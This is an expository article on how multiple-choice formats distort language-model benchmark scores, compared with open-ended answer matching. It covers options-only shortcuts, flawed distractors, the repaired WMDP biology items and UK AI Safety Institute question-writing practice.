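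### Answers in words, and the questions that drop out

Safety questions rarely have a numerical answer that a program can check. To cover answers in words, two of the researchers marked 800 replies to MMLU-Pro questions by hand (200 each from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) and 792 replies to GPQA Diamond (one from each model to each of the 198 questions). They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA question with its four replies.

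The larger answer matchers agreed with the human marks about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice agreed with the human marks much less on both question sets. Some caution is needed because the questions were too specialised for the annotators to judge from their own knowledge, so they compared each reply with the stored answer, as the answer matchers do. If a stored answer is wrong or incomplete, the humans and the matchers will make the same mistake, and their agreement will still be high.

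The researchers also had to throw out many questions, because some refer to the options ("Which of the following ...") and others are too vague without them. DeepSeek-V3 first rated every MMLU-Pro question from 1 to 10 for how well it would work without options, and a cut-off of 8 left about 5,500 of 12,000. The two annotators then sampled 800 of these and judged that only 493 were specific enough and had a single correct answer. If the sample is typical, fewer than 30% of MMLU-Pro questions are usable without options, compared with 64% of those in GPQA Diamond (126 of 198).

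This filtering removed a much larger share of the questions in law, psychology and history than in subjects with numerical answers, such as physics and engineering. That matters because options can expose errors in calculations. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double their volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Without options, Gemma-3-27B calculated the entropy gained by the gas, 2.89 joules per kelvin, and stopped. The correct answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much as the gas gains. None of the ten options is 2.89, so a model that gets this figure can detect the error and try again. The options for a factual question in microbiology may not expose an error in this way, and the experiment can't show whether the gap would be larger or smaller for such questions.

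On the 126 remaining GPQA Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points across the models when the options were removed, and the best model scored 60%. Vague questions can't account for the fall, because the annotators had already removed them. Blind guessing can't account for it either, because with four options it would lift a model only from 60% to 70%, and the best model must have scored above 80% with options if it lost as much as the others. Chandak and colleagues conclude that question sets that no longer seem useful as multiple choice can still distinguish between strong models when the options are removed.

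### Changed rankings and a surprising bill

Multiple-choice questions inflate some models' scores more than others, so they can mislead even a tester who only wants to know which of two models is better. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models with and without options and found that the order changed. Without options, Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, as did Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout in the GPQA Diamond ranking. Smaller commercial models such as GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest that companies tune these smaller models for conversation, whereas developers of open models often advertise their multiple-choice results.

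Some of the changes are probably noise. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so models a few points apart can easily swap places. The researchers tested the changes for statistical significance, and several were significant. The ranking hardly depended on the answer matcher. When they replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B, a few models changed rank, but none significantly.

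Evaluating the 17 models by answer matching cost no more than multiple choice when DeepSeek-V3 did the matching, and less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout, even though matching requires a second model. All 17 models wrote longer replies when they saw options, and the extra text cost more than the answer matcher's short replies. The models typically began by solving the problem as if there were no options. If their result was not on the list, they started again or went through the options one by one, as a model could easily do on the nitrogen question.

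### When the model sees the options

The longer replies suggest that models do much of their work on the options themselves. Raman and colleagues tested this by changing the order of the question, reasoning and options. They used 27 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to OpenAI's o3, and 15 question sets, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and STEER-ME (economics). Some were reasoning models, which always write out a chain of thought before answering. The others can also reply with a single letter if the prompt tells them to.

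| Order of events | What the model can do with the options |
|---|---|
| Question and options, reasoning, letter | Use them throughout |
| Question, reasoning, written answer | Nothing, because it never sees them |
| Question, reasoning, options, letter at once | Match them with an answer it has already worked out |
| Question, reasoning, options, more reasoning, letter | Match them with its answer, or reconsider |

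The researchers subtract from the ordinary multiple-choice score what the model would have scored by solving the same questions and guessing blindly on the rest. They call the remainder exploitation. If A is the score with options, F the score without and m the number of options,

E = A − ( F + (1 − F)/m )

The expression in brackets is the guessing formula from the previous section, with F in place of k. A model that scores 60% without options and 95% with four options has an E of 95 − 70 = 25 points.

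In the published results, every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when it saw the options before reasoning than when it never saw them, and the difference was larger still for reasoning models. Nearly every model still had a positive remainder after the correction for guessing. The 30-to-40-point range cannot apply to o3, which scored 77% without options and so could gain at most 23 points. With four options, its E could be at most about 17 points. This ceiling also explains why the reasoning models that gained most from the options tended to be small. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that did better without options had less left to gain.

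The same ceiling makes these figures less informative about frontier models in late 2026, which are several generations newer than o3. A model that solves 95% of MATH without options can gain at most 5 percentage points from them, however well it uses them. The gap can still be large on questions the model finds hard.

Strict scoring of the free answers probably widened the gap. Raman and colleagues wrote a short program to grade the answers instead of using a language model, which can have biases of its own. The program rounds the stored answer to as many decimal places as the tested model gives and then requires the two to be equal. If the stored answer is 2.89 and the model writes 2.887, the program marks it wrong, although the model may only have rounded less. Chandak and colleagues allowed errors of up to 1% and still found a fall of more than 20 points on GPQA Diamond, so strict scoring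 is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Another innocent explanation is that models solve a problem almost correctly and then pick the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found that this accounted for about 23% of the cases in which reasoning models were right with options and wrong without them, but 86% of such cases for Google's Gemma-3 12B. The same gap between formats can therefore have different causes, and a tester would have to read the replies to tell them apart.

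### Reasoning first, options second

In the two-stage format, the model first works through the question without options. The tester then adds the options to the conversation, and the model has to name a letter immediately. In the PCR example, a model might conclude that something in the sample is blocking the reaction and then pick option B. If it concluded instead that the sample DNA had broken down, no option would match, and it would have no chance to reason its way to B by elimination. A simple program can still score the final answer, because it is a letter.

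According to Raman and colleagues, multiple choice remained a good proxy for what a model can do in practice as long as the model did all its reasoning before it saw the options. This suggests that multiple choice becomes a worse proxy mostly because models can reason about the options, and less because the options are present.

The format has problems of its own. Models sometimes solve the question and then name the wrong letter. The share of such cases varied from under 1% for Llama-3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B, a strong model that evidently had trouble with the second step. The researchers therefore counted a question as correct if the model got it right either in writing or by letter. With this combined score S, and O for the score when the model sees only the options, they measured how much a model gains from seeing question and options together:

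E = (A − O) − (S − 1/m)

Suppose a model scores 90% on ordinary four-option questions, 35% on the options alone and 70% on the combined measure. The result is (90 − 35) − (70 − 25) = 10 points. All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive result. The calculation is somewhat conservative, since a model could have properly solved some of the questions it can answer from the options alone.

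Reasoning models are harder to test in this two-stage format because, instead of answering with a letter at once, they reason again when they see the options, which lets them eliminate wrong answers. The Qwen3 models were a useful exception because testers can switch off their reasoning for the second step. They gained more from seeing the question and options together than any of the ordinary models did. Many frontier models now reason by default, so a tester first has to check whether the model allows a reply without further reasoning.

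### Removing the right answer from the list

Elimination is also harder when the right answer may be missing from the options. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". This replaced the right answer in one question out of m and a wrong answer in the rest. They combined this with the two-stage format and let reasoning models reason again after seeing the options. Accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than with ordinary multiple choice.

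A model that scores 90% on four-option questions and never picks the new option would miss the quarter of questions where that option is correct, and so lose 22.5 points. The actual models lost less, so they must have recognised some of the cases where the right answer was missing. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 model chose the new option in 58% of the questions where it was correct. When it chose that option, it was right 85% of the time. QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, was right only 21% of the time. Smaller models lost the most points. The researchers take this as a sign that large models can exploit the options even when the right answer is missing, but large models also solve more of the questions without any options, which would limit their losses just as well.

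Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models on a more drastic version, in which "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option and so became the correct choice. They describe the effects as strong and argue that the change breaks superficial associations between a question and its familiar answer. A model that has memorised the answer to a published question can no longer select it and has to work out that the other options are wrong.

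In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions that offered neither the right answer nor an option to say it was missing. Many models chose a wrong answer anyway, including on high-stakes medical questions. This was common in models with alignment training, which is meant to make them helpful. Base models, which have not had this training, declined more readily, and larger base models declined more often than smaller ones. The letter a model chooses is therefore not always an answer it would have given or defended without the list.

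The same doubt applies to wrong answers. In ordinary tests, the wrong option a pupil chooses is supposed to reveal what the pupil has misunderstood. Raman and colleagues report, in the version of their study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made, so a tester who wants to know why a model failed should read its written answer.

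### Option order and the extraction of the letter

The order of the options can affect scores even when every model sees the same options. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which models favoured certain positions, such as A over B, and in which reordering the options changed the ranking of models. Suppose that a model knows 40% of the answers and picks A whenever it is unsure. If A is correct in 20% of the remaining questions, the model scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52%. If A is correct in 30% of them, it scores 58%. Asking each four-option question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, gives 55% regardless of the original order, but takes four times as many queries.

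Models score close to human experts on multiple-choice medical tests, but Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReMedQA* against claims of clinical readiness. In their view, a single accuracy score is a poor proxy for competence, partly because some models change their answers.

The tester also has to find out which letter the model chose. The two usual methods are to compare the probabilities the model gives each letter and to search its response for a pattern such as "Answer: C". Molfese and colleagues compared both with xFinder, a language model trained to extract the answer from a longer text. The table gives the average accuracy of their eight models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions.

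| Prompt | Letter probabilities | Pattern search | xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options, no further instructions | 58.3% | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Asks the model to reason first | Not applicable | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Requires a fixed answer format | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Includes five solved examples | 60.5% | 60.3% | 60.7% |

The differences are small next to a gap of 30 points, but large enough to change a conclusion. Prompts with solved examples beat prompts that ask for reasoning by 2.7 points when pattern search extracts the answers, but by only 0.4 points when xFinder does. The pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of the replies that contained reasoning (11.3% of those on science and mathematics), compared with 0.6% when the prompt required a fixed format. On the science and mathematics questions, however, scores measured by xFinder were 3.6 points lower with the fixed format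 than with reasoning first, so making the letter easy to find may lower the score by keeping the model from reasoning first.

Four people also read 1,000 replies and noted the intended answer. When the model had reasoned first, pairs of readers agreed with each other at 0.97 on a score that corrects for chance. The readers agreed with the better of two xFinder versions at 0.90 and with the pattern search at 0.84. Many of the difficult replies contradict themselves. In one, the model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The readers judged that such replies had no valid answer, but xFinder usually accepted the final letter. The researchers constructed 1,000 replies of this kind, and the better version of xFinder rejected only 1.9% of them.

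They also found that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. Given deliberately ambiguous replies that named no answer, the larger version chose a letter in up to 68% of cases, depending on the question set and the wording. On two of the sets, up to 90% of the letters it chose were correct. The tested model then gets credit for correct answers that came from the extraction model. Unclear replies are therefore a problem even in a format that is supposed to need no judgement, though larger models than the ones tested may write fewer of them.

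### One item in four formats

Comparing averages does not show whether a model succeeds on the same questions in each format. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, looked at this question by question. They took items from six multiple-choice sets, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and had language models rewrite each one as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a gap and an open question. Each format came in three wordings. The result was a collection of 11,842 items in 142,104 versions. A model solves an item in one format if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. The main measure is

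robustness = (share of items solved in all four formats) / (share solved in at least one)

GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, solved only 12% of the items in all four formats, but some of this inconsistency comes from lucky guesses and faulty rewriting. By guessing, a model that knows nothing would solve a true-or-false item half the time and get at least two of three four-option wordings right about 16% of the time. With these two formats, it would solve 58% of the items in at least one format and none in all four. Human reviewers also judged that about 8% of the rewritten versions they checked did not preserve the answer.

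The second half of the study is more informative for safety testing because it compares the same model before and after additional training. When Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on all four formats, the share of items it solved in every format rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. A comparable amount of training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly raised the multiple-choice score and left consistency across formats almost unchanged. Expanding 30% of the training items into several formats was enough to get most of the benefit. A new version of a model can therefore score higher on multiple-choice questions because it has practised the format, without improving as much on open questions.

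### The case for multiple choice

The strongest advantage of multiple choice is that nobody can dispute the score once the correct letter is known. A written answer needs a grader's judgement, which a model could learn to exploit. The matchers used by Chandak and colleagues accept additional information, so a reply to the PCR question that lists the template, the primers, the enzyme and the temperature might pass when the stored answer is "the template DNA". The researchers did not test whether models could get credit by giving vague or multiple answers, and they expect that stronger matchers may become necessary once developers optimise for this kind of test. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only when another model grades it.

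They also point out that answer matching has only recently become reliable. When they used Llama 2 7B, released in July 2023, as a matcher, it agreed with the human marks about as well as multiple choice did, or slightly better. They nevertheless think testers were right to keep multiple choice at the time, because it consistently measured performance on multiple-choice tests, while a weak matcher measured nothing consistently. Multiple choice also remains the only practical format for many existing questions in law, history and psychology, unless somebody rewrites them.

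Multiple choice is also cheaper when a developer wants to follow a model during training. The costs that Chandak and colleagues calculated are for models that write out their reasoning in both formats, but a tester who only compares the probabilities of four letters needs no written reply. For 1,000 questions, the tester reads 1,000 sets of probabilities. Written answers of 300 tokens each would total 300,000 tokens, and a second model would have to read them all. The developer can therefore afford to repeat the multiple-choice test every few days. Comparing successive versions of one model is also less affected by differences in style than ranking models from several companies, provided that the developer has not added multiple-choice practice to the training data in the meantime.

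The evidence for inflated scores is weakest in this use, too. The largest gaps occurred when models could reason at length about the options, and a model that has to name a letter at once has little chance to do that. Zhang and colleagues defended the format in a 2024 paper, *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*. They also made the multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K that Raman and colleagues later used, taking the distractors from the wrong answers of 60 open models. These distractors are mistakes that models really make, so they should be harder to dismiss than invented ones.

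Because multiple choice is likely to stay in use, Raman and colleagues recommend writing questions that make sense without their options and storing a written answer with each. A developer could then check the letter probabilities throughout training and ask the finished model the same questions without options.

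## Experiments that hide the question and show only the options

Researchers can measure how much the options reveal about the right answer by hiding the question. In an options-only test, the model sees only the candidate answers and has to pick the right one. If there are four options and they contain no clues, it should be right about 25% of the time. A higher score means that right answers differ from wrong ones in some way the model can detect, so it could earn part of its score on the full test without the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

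The four-option PCR item has this weakness. The right answer, a substance in the sample DNA that blocks the reaction, is the longest option and the only one about the sample. Someone who had never heard of PCR could pick it for either reason.

According to *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models can guess answers from the options alone without being trained to do so. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models that saw a few solved examples and then only the options did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

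### What a trained classifier can find

Chandak and colleagues went further and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the list alone. Where a question set came with training questions, they used those. Otherwise they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half. The scores in the last column of the table include the usual correction for guessing, so that sets with different numbers of options are comparable.

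| Question set | Options-only score | Blind guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 93% | 25% | 91% |

Two of these sets were made to fix flaws in earlier ones. In the original TruthfulQA, picking the odd one out of four options gave a high score, so a new version has only one wrong option per question. The classifier still chose correctly 83% of the time on the new version. GoldenSwag is a cleaned selection from HellaSwag, and untrained models find fewer clues in its options. But the trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, where it scored 87%. Checking a revised set only with untrained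 models can therefore miss clues that a trained model would find.

These scores describe the question sets, not the models people test with them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from the MMLU-Pro options alone. But a developer who trains a model on many similar multiple-choice questions may unintentionally teach it some of the same clues.

### Distractors written by machines

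The classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with ten options, slightly higher than the 39% it scored on MMLU with four, even though the six additional distractors lower a blind guesser's chances. One likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo wrote those distractors, while the right answers came from elsewhere. A classifier that recognises GPT-4-Turbo's style can discard those options without knowing the subject. If it discarded all six and did as well on the remaining four as on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to its actual score.

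In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) give the same explanation for HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the distractors. But the problem remains even when a machine writes everything. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options from documents, and their classifier scored 61%. Differences in style between writers can't explain that result. Perhaps the model worded its right answers more carefully than its wrong ones.

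Machine-written distractors can also lower scores because some of them are correct answers. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had language models check the items of several question sets against 19 writing rules. The models flagged implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items, and more than one correct answer in 10% and 22%, even though experts had reviewed the MMLU-Pro distractors. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The stored answer is "zero", but one distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing. The checking models agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the direction of the differences between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is more reliable than the exact percentages.

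### Two repaired versions of the WMDP biology questions

Clues in the answer options of WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge related to weapons, can affect a conclusion about safety. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed documents related to dangerous biology. They wanted to know whether such a model stays ignorant even if someone later tries to train the knowledge back in, so they had to distinguish knowledge from good guessing. WMDP's 1,273 biology questions made this difficult, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. For another experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new biology questions and told it to avoid making the right answer the longest.

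To find WMDP items that could be answered without the question, O'Brien and colleagues gave the options alone to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, which scored 55%, 51% and 50%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared, so its score probably did not come from memorised answers. All three models chose correctly on 405 items, compared with about 20 expected if all three had guessed at random. O'Brien and colleagues removed these items and called the other 868 the robust version. The three models' options-only scores on that version work out at 27% to 34%, which is close to chance. These scores overstate how well the filter works, because it selected items using the same models' answers, and another model might find other clues.

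They also made a cloze version, corrected for answer length, in which the model never sees the options together. OpenAI's o3 identified 197 questions that do not work in this form, such as those that offer "All of the above", and removing them left 1,076. At least 208 of the 405 guessable questions remain, but the model can no longer compare their options.

In the first three columns of results below, the models saw the question and all four options.

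| Model | All 1,273 items | 405 guessable items | 868 robust items | 1,076 cloze items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' model, full training text | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| The same design, strongly filtered text | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | about 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 49.8% |

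The repairs lower every score, but by different amounts. Gemma 3 4B leads the model with the full training text by 8 points on all items and by 9 on the robust ones, yet the two are level in the cloze version. Besides filtering the training text, O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous topics. Circuit breaking suppressed multiple-choice scores slightly better than filtering did, but the order was reversed in the cloze version. When the researchers attacked the filtered models by manipulating their internal activity, multiple-choice scores recovered surprisingly well, but cloze scores did not. They suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

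A cloze score near chance is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. On mathematics, cloze scores were almost unrelated to what a model could answer in its own words, and in this study even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues did rule out one other explanation for the filtered models' low scores, that they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. After extra training on nearly 99,000 documents in that format, a filtered and an unfiltered model each gained about two points on the robust items and stayed about ten points apart.

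Performance on the guessable items also depends on biology. Strong filtering lowered scores from 73% to 49% on the guessable items and from 43% to 35% on the robust items, removing about half of the margin above 25% in both groups. If clues unrelated to biology explained all the success on the guessable items, removing biology from the training text would have made little difference to those scores.

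### Guessing the hidden question

Models that answer correctly from the options alone might therefore be using real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue that they often are in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, which appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without written reasoning.

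All 12 models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised these scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, compared with at least 25 when the models also saw the question. Setting GPT-5 mini to reason for longer improved its options-only score only slightly. These results suggest that reasoning doesn't mainly help models search for superficial clues, since that should have raised the options-only scores considerably.

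The researchers then read 180 samples of options-only reasoning on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a large Qwen3 model. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false as statements (spiders do not eat grass), identified what several options had in common, or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the guess matched 9% and 13% of the time, respectively.

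*BenchMarker* illustrates the difference with a list of Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model can choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It can also notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer the inferred question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger compare the second approach to an informed guess by a student with partial knowledge. In their view, this approach uses skills that the item was meant to test, so a high options-only score does not by itself prove that a question set is faulty.

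The 83% is hard to interpret, however, because a model that picked the right option by a shallow cue and then made up a question to fit it would also often come close to the original. The right answer limits what the question can be. To test whether the written reasoning reflects how the models choose, the researchers altered 42 ARC items, for instance by duplicating the right option or replacing it with nonsense. The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. The researchers still call the reasoning only "soft evidence", and they can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

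*BenchMarker* uses this argument to define a shortcut more strictly. An item counts as a shortcut only if at least two of three frontier models from 2025 find the right option without the question, and the question they infer does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, this reduces the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The share is 12% on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, although the trained classifier found much more to exploit in MMLU-Pro. If models sometimes invent a question to fit their answer, these figures are too low.

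Informed guessing is a problem for a safety test even when it uses knowledge. A model that can reconstruct a question from four options knows something about the subject, but the score does not show whether it could have produced the answer without seeing the options.

### When the model can see the question

These options-only results, from the trained classifier to GPT-5 on ARC, show that the options contain clues and that models can find them, but not that a model relies on the clues when it also has the question. Testing that requires questions on which relying on the clues would lower the model's score.

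*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) builds such a test from pairs of questions that have the same two options but different right answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". The first question asks what some aerosols block when they lower temperatures, and the second asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that ignores the questions gives the same answer to both and scores 50%.

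To avoid writing new questions, they searched 7,611 existing ones, mostly about common sense and school science, for pairs in which the right answer to each question was a wrong option for the other. This gave them 820 questions. They then ranked 12 models from families such as Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma on the original questions and on the pairs, with the questions visible both times. Any model that owed its rank to clues in the options should have fallen, but none fell far. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt. This means that about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

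The experiment shows that clues did not determine the ranking, but they may still have affected the scores. If every model gained ten points from them, the order would stay the same. The models are also old and lacked the long reasoning of current ones. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that when the reasoning models they tested could see the question, they still occasionally mentioned shallow cues, but usually after solving the problem. Without reasoning, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well on SuperGPQA with the question hidden as with it visible, so clues in the options may account for much of their ordinary scores there.

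This is consistent with the large gains that Raman and colleagues measured when models saw the options before reasoning. A model has to read the question to eliminate an option or check a calculation against the list, so it can gain a great deal from the options in these ways without using the clues that an options-only test detects.

### Repairing an item

A writer can remove the clues from the PCR item by making every option a problem with the sample, in the same form and at the same length:

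- (A) The sample contains too little DNA.
- (B) The sample contains a PCR inhibitor.
- (C) The sample contains only broken DNA.
- (D) The sample contains no target DNA.

The question now has to include the fact that decides between the options. The positive control worked and the sample gave no band, but it gave a clear band after the technician diluted it tenfold. The answer is B, because dilution weakens an inhibitor but doesn't help if the DNA is scarce, broken or of the wrong kind.

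Even this list has an odd one out, since B is the only option that does not describe the DNA. The remedy is to reuse the list with another question, as in Balepur and Rudinger's pairs. Suppose the sample contains plenty of intact DNA, and a known template added to the same tube gives its usual band. This rules out A, B and C, so the answer is D. A model that always picks B now gets one of the two questions right. With two more questions, whose answers are A and C, it would get one in four right, which is no better than chance.

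Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tried a simpler repair on an ARC item that asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out. The repair had moved the clue to a wrong option instead of removing it.

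### Rules for a whole question set

The 19 rules in *BenchMarker* come from a rubric that educators have used for two decades. They require, among other things, one right answer, plausible distractors and options that fit the question grammatically. Question sets made from student examinations broke fewer of these rules than sets written by online workers or programs. Across the question sets, models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 84% on the others. Removing the faulty items moved some of the ten models tested by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number at random did. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking, which suggests that careless wording deserves attention first. Not every rule suits every purpose, since the rubric discourages "none of the above", an option that makes elimination harder for a model.

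Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber recommend using the same writer, source and method for all the options in a set. They also describe filtering, in which testers train simple models to exploit shortcuts and discard the items those models solve. Filtering by options-only success also discards sound items that a model answered by inferring the question. Testers can keep more of these items by reading the inferred questions first. *Artifacts or Abduction* suggests publishing the options-only score next to the ordinary one, as a more demanding baseline than chance.

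Faulty items also leave traces in the results. If only one of ten models solves an item, it matters whether that is the best model or the worst. Item response theory, a method from educational testing that Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber recommend, makes this distinction. In a common version, the probability that a model of ability θ answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the item and a shows how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is negative, weaker models do better than stronger ones, and the stored answer may well be wrong.

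They would first ask whether multiple choice is the right format. For a real task such as programming, they advise testing the task directly. For knowledge, they suggest short-answer questions, or a format in which the model picks an option and explains its choice. In one of their examples, a model has to say what heat, light and sound are forms of. It picks "fuel" but writes "energy" in its explanation, so it might deserve partial credit. A right choice with a poor explanation would reveal a gap that the chosen letter alone would not. This format needs a reliable way to grade explanations, though.

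Language models cannot yet edit such items reliably. *BenchMarker* asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a large Qwen model to correct TruthfulQA items, and gave them a list of the errors in each item. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error.

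## How the UK AI Safety Institute writes open-ended questions

Open-ended questions remove the clues that answer options give, but the writer must decide in advance which of many possible replies deserve credit. A post by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describes how staff at the UK AI Safety Institute did this while writing hundreds of questions over several months. The institute's index of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists it without a date, between entries of 19 and 25 September 2024. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, only on 12 September, so most of the experience in the post must come from older models.

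The post is a case report by practitioners. It contains no experiment comparing formats, none of the institute's questions and few numbers. Readers can learn what the institute does and what went wrong, but they can't check whether a different procedure would have worked better. Some of the secrecy is unavoidable, because detailed work on how someone might cause harm relies on sensitive information, and public questions tend to end up in the training data of new models.

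### Two reasons for leaving out the options

The post gives two reasons for preferring open-ended questions: they resemble real use, and they leave a model no options to rule out.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give no figures on real use. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain the widely used testing program lm-eval, share their concern. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), they object that popular knowledge tests look more like exam papers than like anything people ask a model. But the institute itself soon sounded more cautious. Its post of 24 October 2024, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, states that automated tests, including short open-ended questions, do not mirror real-world use and cannot support strong claims on their own.

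The two posts can be reconciled, because an open-ended question is closer to real use than a list of four options but is still a single message with no follow-up. In real use, a technician whose first fix failed would write back. The institute therefore uses the quick tests mainly to decide what to investigate next. They take a few days, and a worrying or surprising result leads to slower work by hand and, in serious cases, to full testing by experts and sometimes trials with people. A score that is too high wastes some effort, but if the score is too low, nobody may investigate further. The institute lists such false negatives among its open questions.

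On the problem of elimination, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen cite LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of questions on practical biology research. Its creators had noted that models reached right answers by ruling out wrong ones. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe the older set's multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier. The new set mostly asks models to answer in their own words, and they score 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the old one. The drop can't be attributed only to removing the options, because the tasks also became harder in other ways. A model may now have to find the right paper first, or read a DNA sequence from a file.

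Better evidence came after the institute's post. Chandak and colleagues published their comparison of formats about ten months later, in July 2025, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) added a small test outside science. Six chatbots answered 150 news questions from 6 April 2026 in both formats. They scored 86.9% with five options and 70% to 71% without options, depending on the grader. Blind guessing on the questions they couldn't answer would have raised 71% only to about 77%.

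The researchers report that comparisons between chatbots held in both formats, whereas Chandak and colleagues found that some rankings changed. Even if rankings never changed, the institute would have a reason to avoid answer options, because it wants to know whether a model does better than a given group of people. That depends on the model's score as well as its rank.

Open-ended answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. Paying people to mark every answer is slow and expensive, so the institute has experts mark a sample and a language model mark the rest.

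### From a risk model to a question

The UK AI Safety Institute starts with a risk model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where help from an AI model would make a difference. Question writers then consider what would follow if a model always answered a given question correctly. If nothing would follow, the question is not worth asking, even if it is hard.

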